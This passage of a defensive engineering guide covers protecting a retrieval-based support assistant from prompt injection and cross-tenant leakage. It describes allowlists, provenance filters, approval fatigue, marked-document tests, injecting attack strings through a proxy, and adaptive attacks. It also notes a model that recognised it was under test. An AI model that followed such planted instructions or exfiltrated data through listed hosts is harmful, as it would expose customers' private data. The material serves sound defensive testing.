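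The company has already closed the obvious ways for data to leak by cutting its allowlist to eight hosts and restricting images in replies. Microsoft had an allowlist too, and one of the hosts on it relayed data. The provenance filter matters most if the company has made a similar mistake, because the filter ensures that a planted ticket and an open route out are never available in the same conversation.

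It does much less to prevent bad advice. An employee who asks why the import failed, with tickets included, may still read a stranger's false explanation and change a setting because of it. The reply should mark which statements come from a public ticket. The company can also reserve at least three of the five places for staff documents, so that a stranger who files ten tickets cannot push all the genuine notes out of the results. Reserving places would not stop an injection, which needs only one chunk.

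A support assistant loses a lot when ordinary questions can no longer draw on old tickets, which are often the best record of how somebody solved a problem. The company can recover some of this material by splitting each ticket into the stranger's messages and the staff's replies. If 200 of the 600 chunks contained only staff replies, an ordinary question would search 2,100 chunks instead of 1,900.

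When answering a question about a ticket, the assistant can read that an import stopped with an error, but it cannot open Product B's documentation to look the error up. Storing copies of the eight sites from a nightly crawl would solve this. The copies would also need provenance labels, and the forum's pages would count as text from outsiders.

When the assistant must act on a ticket, for example by sending an email, a separate model without tools can read the ticket first. That model should return only values from fixed lists, such as the product, the error code and the urgency, and ordinary code should reject anything else. The assistant then works from those values and never sees the ticket's text. A planted ticket could still make the first model choose the wrong product or mark a trivial request as urgent, but it could not pass on a recipient or a request for a contract, because the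 lists contain no such entries. The assistant would also miss details the lists don't cover, such as that the import fails only on the first day of the month.

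## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

A host allowlist blocks useful pages along with harmful ones. The support assistant can no longer open the bug-report site, even when the answer to a customer's question is there. Other restrictions also made agents less useful, as agents completed fewer tasks under some origin-based designs and post-filtering dropped chunks that a customer needed. The loss from a host allowlist is easier to predict, because an operator can estimate it from a log of past tasks before turning the list on.

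### Replaying a log against the list

The log has to come from a period when the agent could open any site. Real customer data should stay out of that trial, since an agent with private data and the open web is exactly what the list is meant to prevent. The support company could let its own staff use the assistant for a month with invented customer records. It then goes through the log in four steps:

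1. For each task, write down the hosts whose pages the answer relied on.
2. Count the tasks whose hosts are all on the draft list.
3. For each missing host, count the tasks that adding it would recover.
4. Next to each count, note who can write on the host and who can receive data through it.

Counting blocked requests instead of affected tasks can understate how much an allowlist limits an agent. An agent that opens five pages per task could make 90% of its requests to listed hosts and still need an unlisted host in half its tasks.

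Suppose the log holds 1,000 tasks. In 870 of them, the assistant needed only the eight listed hosts or no web page at all. Adding the five missing hosts that recover the most tasks would raise that number to 930.

| Missing host | Tasks recovered | Who can write there | Who can see visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-report site | 24 | Anyone with a free account | Owners of any project on the site |
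| Documentation for a database that customers use | 16 | The maker's staff | The maker |
| Community wiki | 9 | Anyone | Everyone, through page statistics |
| Documentation that has moved from shared hosting to its own host name | 7 | The maker's staff | The maker |
| A standards body's site | 4 | Its staff | The standards body |

The bug-report site would recover the most tasks, but the company has already refused it and the wiki because of their public posting and visitor numbers. The other three hosts would recover 27 tasks at little risk, bringing the total to 897. The company should add those three and look for another way to handle the remaining 33 tasks.

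Each additional host would recover only one or two of the last 70 tasks, so the company would have to review at least 35 more to recover them all. It is reasonable to stop adding hosts at this point.

The counts in the table add up only if each of the 60 tasks is missing exactly one host. Adding one host does not recover a task that is missing two, so the operator should recount after each addition.

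Small counts are also unreliable. With 1,000 tasks, the 87% figure has a margin of about two percentage points either way, but a host that recovered four tasks this month might easily recover one or ten the next. The five hosts also look slightly better than they are because the company picked them from the same log it used to count recovered tasks. It can avoid this by choosing hosts from half the tasks and counting recoveries in the other half.

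### What the log misses

Replay overstates the loss when a listed host carries the same material as an unlisted one. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) examined 89 programming tasks and a list of 205 domains that developers often need. The official solutions to 36 tasks used the network, contacting 30 domains in total, and only nine of those were on the list. Yet the list alone made only one task impossible, because a listed host had equivalent software or data for the others.

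That result makes the list look somewhat better than it is. At least two of the substitutes came from Amazon storage, which the list allowed through the entry `*.amazonaws.com`. Anyone handling private data should refuse that wildcard, but more tasks would then fail.

Replaying a log can also understate the loss, because staff may not ask questions they expect the assistant to fail to answer. The log also depends on the search engine behind the agent. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. An operator who changes the model or the search provider should therefore replay a new log.

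### Measured effects on results

Few studies have measured how a host list alone affects an agent's success. Davidovich and colleagues come closest. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks, three times each, with no restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy combined the 205-domain list with a mostly read-only file system and an account without administrator rights. Under it, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

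The host list probably caused only a small part of the fall in success. The researchers also tested an intermediate level that removed administrator rights but left the network open. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the full policy, average success was 72.5% without restrictions, 66.9% at the intermediate level and 65.1% under the full policy. So the host list, the read-only files and some further limits on privileges together accounted for 1.8 points of the 7.4-point fall.

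The study also supports replaying known solutions to predict where a policy will reduce agents' success. Before running any agent, the researchers replayed the official solutions under the strict policy. The agents' success barely changed on the 50 tasks whose solution still worked, from 73.8% to 71.8%, but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution.

Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. About 59% of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time, and 37% were runs that finished with a wrong solution. The network proxy refused requests with a bare error code, and runs that had any refusals averaged 10.5. An operator could try returning a short explanation with the list of permitted hosts, so that the agent doesn't waste time on hosts it can't reach.

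Testing on public problems can exaggerate how much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) audited agents that had network access while repairing bugs in open-source projects. In 312 of 439 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent looked up the published repair. Among scored runs, 96% of those that looked it up passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The researchers discarded all these results and blocked access at the network instead of in the prompt. An operator comparing an agent with and without an allowlist should use tasks whose answers are not already online.

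### A closed collection compared with the open web

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a restriction stricter than a host allowlist on question answering. An Icelandic public service that explains the European Union answered 287 questions twice, once with a Gemini model that could use only about 670 articles written by experts, and once with the model searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

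The reviewers judged that the open-web version answered the question in 91.5% of their evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the version limited to the closed collection. Nobody had updated the collection's articles since 2013, which explains much of the gap, so a well-maintained list should reduce usefulness far less. When the collection had nothing suitable, the model's answer usually stated this. A support assistant that reports having no source does less harm than one that guesses, but the employee still has to look elsewhere.

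Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers rated 87% of those from the closed collection as publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the open web. They also objected to at least one source in 35% of the open-web answers, mostly because they considered it untrustworthy. Usually only one reviewer judged each answer, and reviewers could see whether it came from the closed collection or the open web.

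Asking the model to prefer certain sites had little effect. With a list of trusted domains in the prompt, 21% of citations came from those domains, compared with 12% without the list. An operator who relies on the prompt alone keeps the coverage of the open web and most of its risks.

Operators can't tell from these results how much usefulness their own agent would lose, and the best way to measure that is to run the same tasks with and without the list. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tests three of Perplexity's search models with and without a restriction to medical guideline sites. Half of its 130 neurology questions ask for facts and half describe a case. The support company could similarly separate error-code lookups from questions about why an import fails, which are more likely to need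 an unexpected source.

### Warnings that people stop reading

Some operators let the user approve an unlisted host instead of refusing it. The blocked tasks can then go ahead, but OpenAI argues that people who see many warnings learn to click through them. If the support assistant asked for approval whenever it needed an unlisted host, users would see a warning in about one task in ten, even with the three new hosts on the list.

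The best published figures come from Claude Code, which by default used to ask before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

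The testers were working on a project set up for the study, so they may have been less careful than with their own code. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check called auto mode. The requests concerned commands rather than web hosts, but a host name probably gives a tired user even less to judge by.

People review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. An agent could therefore ask once, at the start of a task, for access to all the sites it expects to use. *ceLLMate* similarly asks the user to confirm a set of policies before the agent begins.

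Setting limits in advance also reduces how often an agent asks for approval. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands run without approval within fixed limits on files and hosts, and Anthropic reported 84% fewer requests in internal testing. OpenAI limits requests to the cases that matter most. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), when ChatGPT's URL check asks for confirmation, it shows the user the information that would go to a third party. Seeing the actual information, such as their own address, gives the user something concrete to decide about.

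In auto mode, another model makes most decisions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 harmful actions the agent had attempted in real work. Because such a model can make mistakes, it should supplement a host list rather than replace it.

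### Letting people request hosts

An operator who blocks unlisted hosts needs a way for people to request access to them. In the sandbox of Anthropic's Claude Code, the user decides whether to allow a new domain as soon as a command tries to reach it. This is fast, but the user is in the middle of a task and wants to finish it.

The support company can have its fetch tool record each refused host along with the question that led to it. An engineer then reviews the record every week and decides which hosts to add, using the same criteria as for the original list. Each approved entry should have an expiry date. The employee whose question failed still gets no help that day, and the company has to keep up the weekly reviews.

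An attacker can push their own site up the list of refused hosts by injecting instructions that make the agent keep trying to open it. Before treating a high number of refusals as a sign of demand, the engineer should count how many different customers needed the host and check who owns it.

### Reading stored copies

An operator can also give the agent stored copies of pages, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does. OpenAI introduced the mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations such as companies, schools and health providers, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI said most people don't need it and aimed it at users such as executives and security teams.

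Besides restricting browsing to stored pages, Lockdown Mode limits or turns off images in replies, Deep Research (which writes long reports from many sources), Agent Mode, file downloads, live connections to other services, and network access for programs made in ChatGPT's Canvas editor. Administrators of business accounts can keep selected apps available, down to individual actions within them. Users lose most of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent, so the mode suits someone handling a confidential merger better than someone planning a holiday.

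The support company needs a much smaller version. If it crawls its listed hosts every night, it could add the wiki and the relevant projects on the bug-report site to that crawl. If day-old pages are good enough for all 33 tasks that need those two hosts, the assistant can again complete 930 tasks without contacting either host. It would miss any bug report filed that morning, which may be the one a customer is asking about during an outage. As with tickets, the assistant should read these copies only in conversations where its sending tools are off.

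### Browsing while logged out

An agent that works in a user's own browser normally has access to the user's accounts. If it instead uses a separate browser profile with no saved passwords or active logins, a prompt injection cannot make it buy anything or delete an account in the user's name. The agent also loses access to the user's orders, subscriptions and private pages, so it can compare prices but not check whether a parcel has shipped.

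Logging out does not protect anything already in the agent's context. If the user pasted a contract into the conversation, an injection can still make the agent send it out through a URL. The support assistant never logs in anywhere, so logging out would not affect it.

### A separate agent for the open web

Splitting the work between two agents can recover some of the tasks that need rarely used hosts. One agent has the customer's documents and can reach only the hosts on the short list. The other can open any site but has no private data, and it returns its findings in a fixed format. The support company has already considered a similar arrangement for reading tickets.

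For a question about a failed import, the open-web agent might receive a product name, a version number and an error code. It would return whether the error is a known bug, which version fixes it and the date of the source. As with the tickets, ordinary code would reject anything else, so a prompt injection could make an answer wrong but could not pass on an instruction.

The request needs as much care as the answer. If the first agent could write it freely, an injection in a ticket might make the agent include private data, which the second agent would then send to the open web. Code should therefore fill in the request's fields from the employee's question and the customer's account record, using only values from fixed lists.

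The fixed form loses detail here too. The open-web agent could report that version 4.3 fixes the fault, but could not explain a six-step workaround. If 40 of the last 70 tasks need only facts like the version number, the support assistant would complete 970 of the 1,000. Each of those tasks also requires at least one more model call. Davidovich and colleagues cite a related design called CaMeL, which separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads untrusted text. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens, and its task success rate fell by several percentage points.

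Anthropic's Claude Code uses a looser arrangement when it passes part of a job to a second agent. A classifier checks the assignment, then checks the second agent's actions before the result comes back. If the second check flags a possible problem, the main agent still receives the result, with a warning attached. This preserves the detail in the result but depends on one model detecting the attack and another acting on the warning.

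### When a list suits the task

An allowlist works well when an agent does the same job repeatedly. In the support assistant's log, which is typical of such work, eight hosts cover 87% of the tasks and a few more cover most of the rest. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) argues for specialised agents with limits enforced in code, instead of one agent that can browse anywhere. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, reports that the agent completed about 85% of a set of 53 browser challenges, compared with about 50% for earlier agents. That score measures how well the agent operates web pages, so it doesn't show that the limits left the agent just as useful.

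A fixed allowlist suits open research poorly, because each new question may need sites that no earlier question did. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports the popularity ranks of the domains that AI search tools returned, with a median of 713 for ChatGPT and 3,805 for Gemini. A list of the 1,000 most popular sites would therefore leave out more than half of the domains Gemini returned. It would also admit Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post.

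Narrowing the sources for each question can still help research. *Careful Queries, Credible Results* (2025) trained a model to limit its own searches to particular sites. On a set of multi-step questions, the model scored 2.3% higher than a rival that browsed more widely. This method doesn't provide security, because the model picks the sites itself.

For research, it is usually better to restrict the private data an agent can access than the sources it can read. If the support company's engineers want an agent to investigate unfamiliar faults across the web, they should run it separately, logged out and without access to any customer's documents. An engineer can then read its findings and decide what to tell the customer.

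## Testing that the restrictions hold

A broken check is easy to miss because the agent keeps answering questions without it. The support company should test the host check and tenant filter first, since those tests are quick and a fault in either would also distort the results of the slower injection tests.

| Order | Test | When to run it | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed set of URLs against the checker | Every release | The tool fetches a URL it should refuse, or refuses one it should fetch |
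| 2 | Ownership of the listed domains | Weekly | A registration record has changed or will soon expire |
| 3 | Review of refused requests | Weekly | Several conversations tried to reach the same unknown host, or the log has no refusals at all |
| 4 | Marked documents | After every re-indexing and permission change | One customer's search returns another customer's mark |
| 5 | Injections on listed hosts | Before launch, and after any change to the model, the prompt or the fetch tool | The agent does what the planted text asks |

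### Running test URLs through the checker

The first test needs a file of URLs, each listed with its correct result. The file should include some that the tool is allowed to fetch, because a checker that refuses everything would pass a test containing only forbidden URLs.

| Kind of URL | Correct result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary page on each listed host | Fetch |
| A listed host in capital letters or with a trailing dot | Fetch |
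| A page on an unlisted host | Refuse |
| An unlisted host with a listed name in the login details | Refuse |
| An unlisted host whose name begins or ends with a listed name | Refuse |
| A listed name with one letter swapped for a look-alike | Refuse |
| `http`, an unusual port or a numeric address | Refuse |
| A URL that does not parse | Refuse |
| A listed test host that redirects to an unlisted one | Refuse the second request |
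| A listed test host whose name points to an internal address | Refuse |

The last two rows need test hosts that the company controls and adds to the allowlist only in its test build. The company should also own the unlisted destination and log every visit there, because a tool can report a refusal after it has contacted the host. If the company also runs the DNS server for that domain, it can see whether the checker looked up the name before comparing it with the list.

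The test URLs should go through the complete fetch tool, because testing only the function that compares names would miss cases where the check and the HTTP client read the same URL differently. The company should then repeat the tests from every other process that can reach the network. It should also run them against the filter for images and links in replies, using every link format that the chat window displays. Whenever someone finds a new flaw, the company should add a URL that triggers it to the file, so that the tests will catch the flaw if a later release brings it back.

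### Checking who owns the listed domains

SecurityWeek reports that the theft in the ForcedLeak case could easily have gone unnoticed because the data would have gone to a domain that Salesforce trusted. A short script can catch an expiring domain by reading the public registration record of every domain on the allowlist each week and comparing it with a copy saved when the company approved the host.

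- **Creation date.** A new date means that the registration lapsed and somebody registered the domain again. The company should remove the host at once.
- **Expiry date.** If it is less than 60 days away, an engineer should ask the owner whether they intend to renew.
- **Registrar and name servers.** A change may be routine, so the engineer should confirm it through a contact the company already had, and not through one on the site.

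Many records hide the owner's name, which is why the script has to rely on these other fields.

Some entries on the list are names inside another company's domain, and a registration record covers only the domain as a whole. For example, the maker of Product C keeps its documentation in a cloud storage bucket. If it deletes the bucket, another customer of the cloud provider may be able to claim the name, and the provider's registration won't change. The script should therefore also open a known page on each host. If the whole host has disappeared, the company should suspend the entry until the maker explains why.

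### Reading the refused requests

The company already reviews the log of refused hosts each week to decide which ones to add. Reviewers can also use it to confirm that the check is running. In the trial, about one task in ten needed an unlisted host, so at 250 tasks a week, roughly 25 should have a refusal. A week with none probably means that the check or the log has stopped working. A sudden rise after a release suggests that the tool is refusing good pages or that a listed site has moved.

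Each entry in the log of blocked requests should record which pages and chunks were in the context when the agent made the request. If five conversations tried to reach the same unknown host, and all five had read the same forum thread, the thread probably contains a prompt injection. The allowlist blocked these requests, but someone still has to delete the thread and check whether its author could have used a listed host instead. The engineer should also compare the allowlist with the proxy's log of successful connections. Any unlisted host in that log means the restriction failed.

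The retriever's log needs a similar review. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to tools, suggests flagging tenants whose queries repeatedly include another tenant's identifiers. These queries return nothing useful if the filter works, but they may indicate that someone is trying to reach another tenant's data.

### Planting marked documents

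Arceo and Narsing measure tenant separation with the cross-tenant leakage rate. A probe is a search made as one tenant for material that belongs to another:

```
                               probes that return at least one chunk
                               the tenant may not see
cross-tenant leakage rate  =  ---------------------------------------
                               all probes
```

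Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a measure of leaks in the model's answers. For each pair of tenants, they calculate the share of prompts whose answers reveal the other tenant's information, then average over all pairs. The support company should measure leaks in both chunks and answers, because some leaked chunks never show up in an answer, and leaks through a shared cache or conversation memory would not appear in search logs.

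The test also has to establish who owns a chunk without relying on its tenant label, because a mislabeled chunk looks legitimate. The company can plant a document with a unique mark in each tenant's data. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether models reveal private examples in their context, uses random strings of 64 hexadecimal digits and invented facts as marks. A random string will not occur by accident, so one match shows which tenant the chunk came from. An invented fact is more likely to survive when a model rewords the document. A marked ticket could contain both, for example a fault in an import module that doesn't exist, followed by a random string.

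The fake tickets should stay out of real customers' stores, where the assistant might quote them. The company can run the full test on a copy of the system with 40 invented customers, and keep two test customers in the live system for a shorter test.

1. Send in each marked document by the normal route, such as the ticket form or an upload, so that the test also covers the labelling.
2. Log in as the document's owner and search for it. If the search does not find it, the test cannot detect a leak.
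3. Log in as every other tenant and run the same search.
4. Look for marks from other tenants in the returned chunks.
5. Put the same questions to the assistant, then look for the marks in its replies, caches and logs.

With 40 customers, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 combinations of searcher and owner. Filtered searches took Arceo and Narsing about 0.3 seconds each, so the company could test every combination in about eight minutes.

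If the tenants share an index, the tester should first run the probes on the copy with the filter off, because weak probes would find no forbidden documents even if the filter failed. Nearly all of Arceo and Narsing's probes found forbidden documents without the filter, so finding none later with the filter on was evidence that it worked.

Re-indexing can lose labels or put chunks in the wrong index, and a permission change may not reach every copy. To measure how long a permission change takes to apply, the tester should remove a test user's access to a marked document, then search for it as that user every minute until it no longer appears. The delay shows how long a former employee could keep reading documents after losing access.

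A reply without a mark does not prove that the model never saw the document. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) tests its marks against attackers who tell the model to omit or disguise them, so step 4 matters even when step 5 finds nothing. Text derived from documents needs checking too. *CanaryBench* (2026) planted 1,835 strings in conversations and found 51 of them (2.8%) in summaries of groups of conversations. In a small test of shared logs, Zhang and colleagues found that 2 of 20 entries visible to a tenant were leaks.

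Testing from one account can understate the risk of a shared index. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) tested how well attackers could tell whether a document was in an index that adds random noise to its scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty, attackers reached 0.598 with one account and 0.814 with twenty accounts working together. Giving each tenant a separate index avoids this problem.

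### Testing injections on listed hosts

Most injection benchmarks put their hostile text on pages that the tester hosts. An agent restricted to an allowlist won't open those pages, and adding the tester's host to the list changes the policy under test. General scanners avoid this problem by sending attacks straight to the model, but that leaves the fetch tool untested.

IPI-proxy, released in May 2026 by Chen and colleagues, inserts injections into pages that the agent is already allowed to open. The tester routes the agent's traffic through a proxy on the tester's network. When the agent requests a page from a listed host, the proxy forwards the request unchanged, then inserts an injection into the returned page before passing it to the agent. The website does not change, so no other visitor sees the injection.

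A separate program, the tracker, logs any request that an injection causes the agent to send to it. The log shows what an outside attacker would see, and the test requires no change to the agent.

A proxy has to decrypt encrypted pages before it can alter them. *WAREX* (2025) uses a similar proxy to test how agents cope with broken websites. It keeps one encrypted connection to the agent, using its own certificate, and another to the real site. The agent's machine must therefore trust the proxy's certificate. The company should install that certificate only in its test environment, because anyone with the matching key could alter the agent's traffic.

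The tracker's result needs care when the agent has an allowlist. In IPI-proxy's example settings, the tracker runs on the tester's own machine over plain `http`. The support assistant's checker would refuse that address because of its scheme, before it compared the host with the list. The company should give the tracker an ordinary `https` address on an unlisted host and read two logs together:

| Fetch tool's log | Tracker's log | Meaning |
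|---|---|---|
| No request to the tracker | No visit | The agent ignored the injection, or never received it |
| A refused request | No visit | The agent followed the injection and the list stopped it |
| Any | A visit | The list failed |

Only 134 of the 820 strings are attempts at data theft. For the others, the tester has to read the agent's replies and tool calls to see whether it followed the string's instructions.

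The proxy cannot alter pages fetched by a tool that runs on another company's servers, such as Anthropic's web fetch tool. It also handles only HTML, so the company has to test its own document store by filing tickets that contain the same strings.

The way a proxy alters a page can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. In *ClawTrap*, Zhao and Cui (2026) replaced the BBC's home page with an invented one. GPT-5-mini summarised the fake headlines, while GPT-5.4 noticed that the page was wrong and suspected that something was rewriting its traffic. *ClawTrap* gives only a few examples and no success rates. Even so, a tester should check the agent's replies for signs that it recognised the test, and prefer small insertions to whole invented pages.

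### Sampling the combinations

IPI-proxy has 820 attack strings from six published collections. It can embed each one in three ways (as an HTML comment, text hidden by styling, or ordinary prose) at six positions on the page, which makes 14,760 combinations per page. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *ANGLER*, an automated attacker for testing web agents, that one agent run takes between 64 and 300 seconds, depending on the model. Trying every combination once on a single page would therefore take 11 to 51 days.

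The tester can begin by inserting a harmless marker in each of the 18 placements, one placement per run, to see which ones reach the model. If the support assistant's fetch tool extracts only the text of a page's body, for example, the model never receives HTML comments or anything in the page's header or scripts. That leaves eight placements, hidden text and prose, each in four positions.

Choosing strings at random from the whole library would give a poor sample. Nearly half of them, 400, come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to trick a model directly, and Chen and colleagues class only 253 strings as written for the web. It is better to take equal numbers from each type of attack:

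```
types = [behaviour change, prompt theft, data theft,
         new goal, unauthorised action]

for each type in types:
    strings = 64 strings of this type, chosen at random,
              using web strings first
    deal the strings out evenly among the 8 placements
    for each string:
        ask the agent a question that makes it open the page
        record: did the text reach the model?
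                did the agent follow it?
                did the agent answer the question?
```

The test takes 320 runs, or between 6 and 27 hours, and leaves out five strings that are only questions about what the agent can do. A company testing a commercial product should also exclude the 84 strings from WASP, which is not licensed for commercial use. Forum members can add only visible text to a post, so all 320 runs can use prose in the body of the page.

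Huang and colleagues found that average success rates settled after about 75 runs on each of their nine test sites. The company could therefore give each staff-only host about 75 runs, and give the forum the full 320 because any outsider can write there.

The tester needs to record whether the text reached the model and whether the agent answered the question. Otherwise, an agent that never received the text or failed to open the page would count as secure. Failed attacks also make agents less useful. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks without an attack and 44.4% under attack.

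Chen and colleagues report no attack success rates for IPI-proxy. The project's web page ranks prose as the most successful embedding but gives no figures, so the company has nothing to compare its own results with. The company should treat its first run as a baseline for later ones.

### What a clean result proves

If the true leakage rate is `p` and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in `n` probes is `(1 − p)ⁿ`. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

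```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3 / n
```

| Probes without a failure | Highest true rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 64, one attack type in the sample above | 4.6% |
| 90, Arceo and Narsing's injection probes | 3.3% |
| 300, their cross-tenant probes | 1.0% |
| 320, the whole injection sample | 0.9% |
| 1,560, every combination of 40 customers | 0.2% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent probe, then by the same arithmetic the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

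An attacker who faced a true rate of 1% and sent 300 new queries would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The formula also assumes that the probes are independent and resemble what the system will face. Sending one search 300 times counts as one probe, because the filter treats it the same way each time. Even 1,560 different searches provide little evidence about a second search tool that a developer adds later. The probes should therefore cover every way of reaching the documents, including keyword search, summaries and cached answers.

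### When the attacker adapts

The bound describes attacks like those in the sample, but an attacker does not choose at random. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of these defences, but attacks designed for each one succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. IPI-proxy's strings are published, so makers of newer models may also have trained against them.

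Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect. Across eight agents, attacks that learned from earlier attempts succeeded in 20.36% of runs, compared with 15.24% for attacks chosen at random. These averages include attacks placed in the user's own instruction, which source restrictions do not stop. Such attacks succeeded about a third of the time against the two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Attacks placed in a web page succeeded against the same models in only 4.1% and 1.9% of runs, respectively.

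Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even when the attacker learns little from them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance of success against Opus 5 as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to VentureBeat, when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 17.8% of cases on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A test report should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had.

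Adapting an attack helps much less against checks in code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks, using an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter in application code that checked each reply leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) restored attack success against most defences that had stopped its fixed attacks, but notes that rewording an attack does not work against ROPE if ROPE's rules are correct.

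An attacker who cannot argue with a filter will look for a mistake in its rules or a way around it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which the attacker knows the policy. For the support company, that means giving a tester the host list, the filter code and two customer accounts, and asking them to try the following:

- get an outsider's text into the store with a staff label;
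- persuade an engineer to approve a host during the weekly review;
- learn something about another customer from response times or from which requests the system refuses;
- send data out through one of the listed hosts.

The tester should have the same number of days in each round so that the company can compare rounds. The company adds any attack that works as a new case in the URL file, the marked documents or the injection sample, and reruns it at every release.
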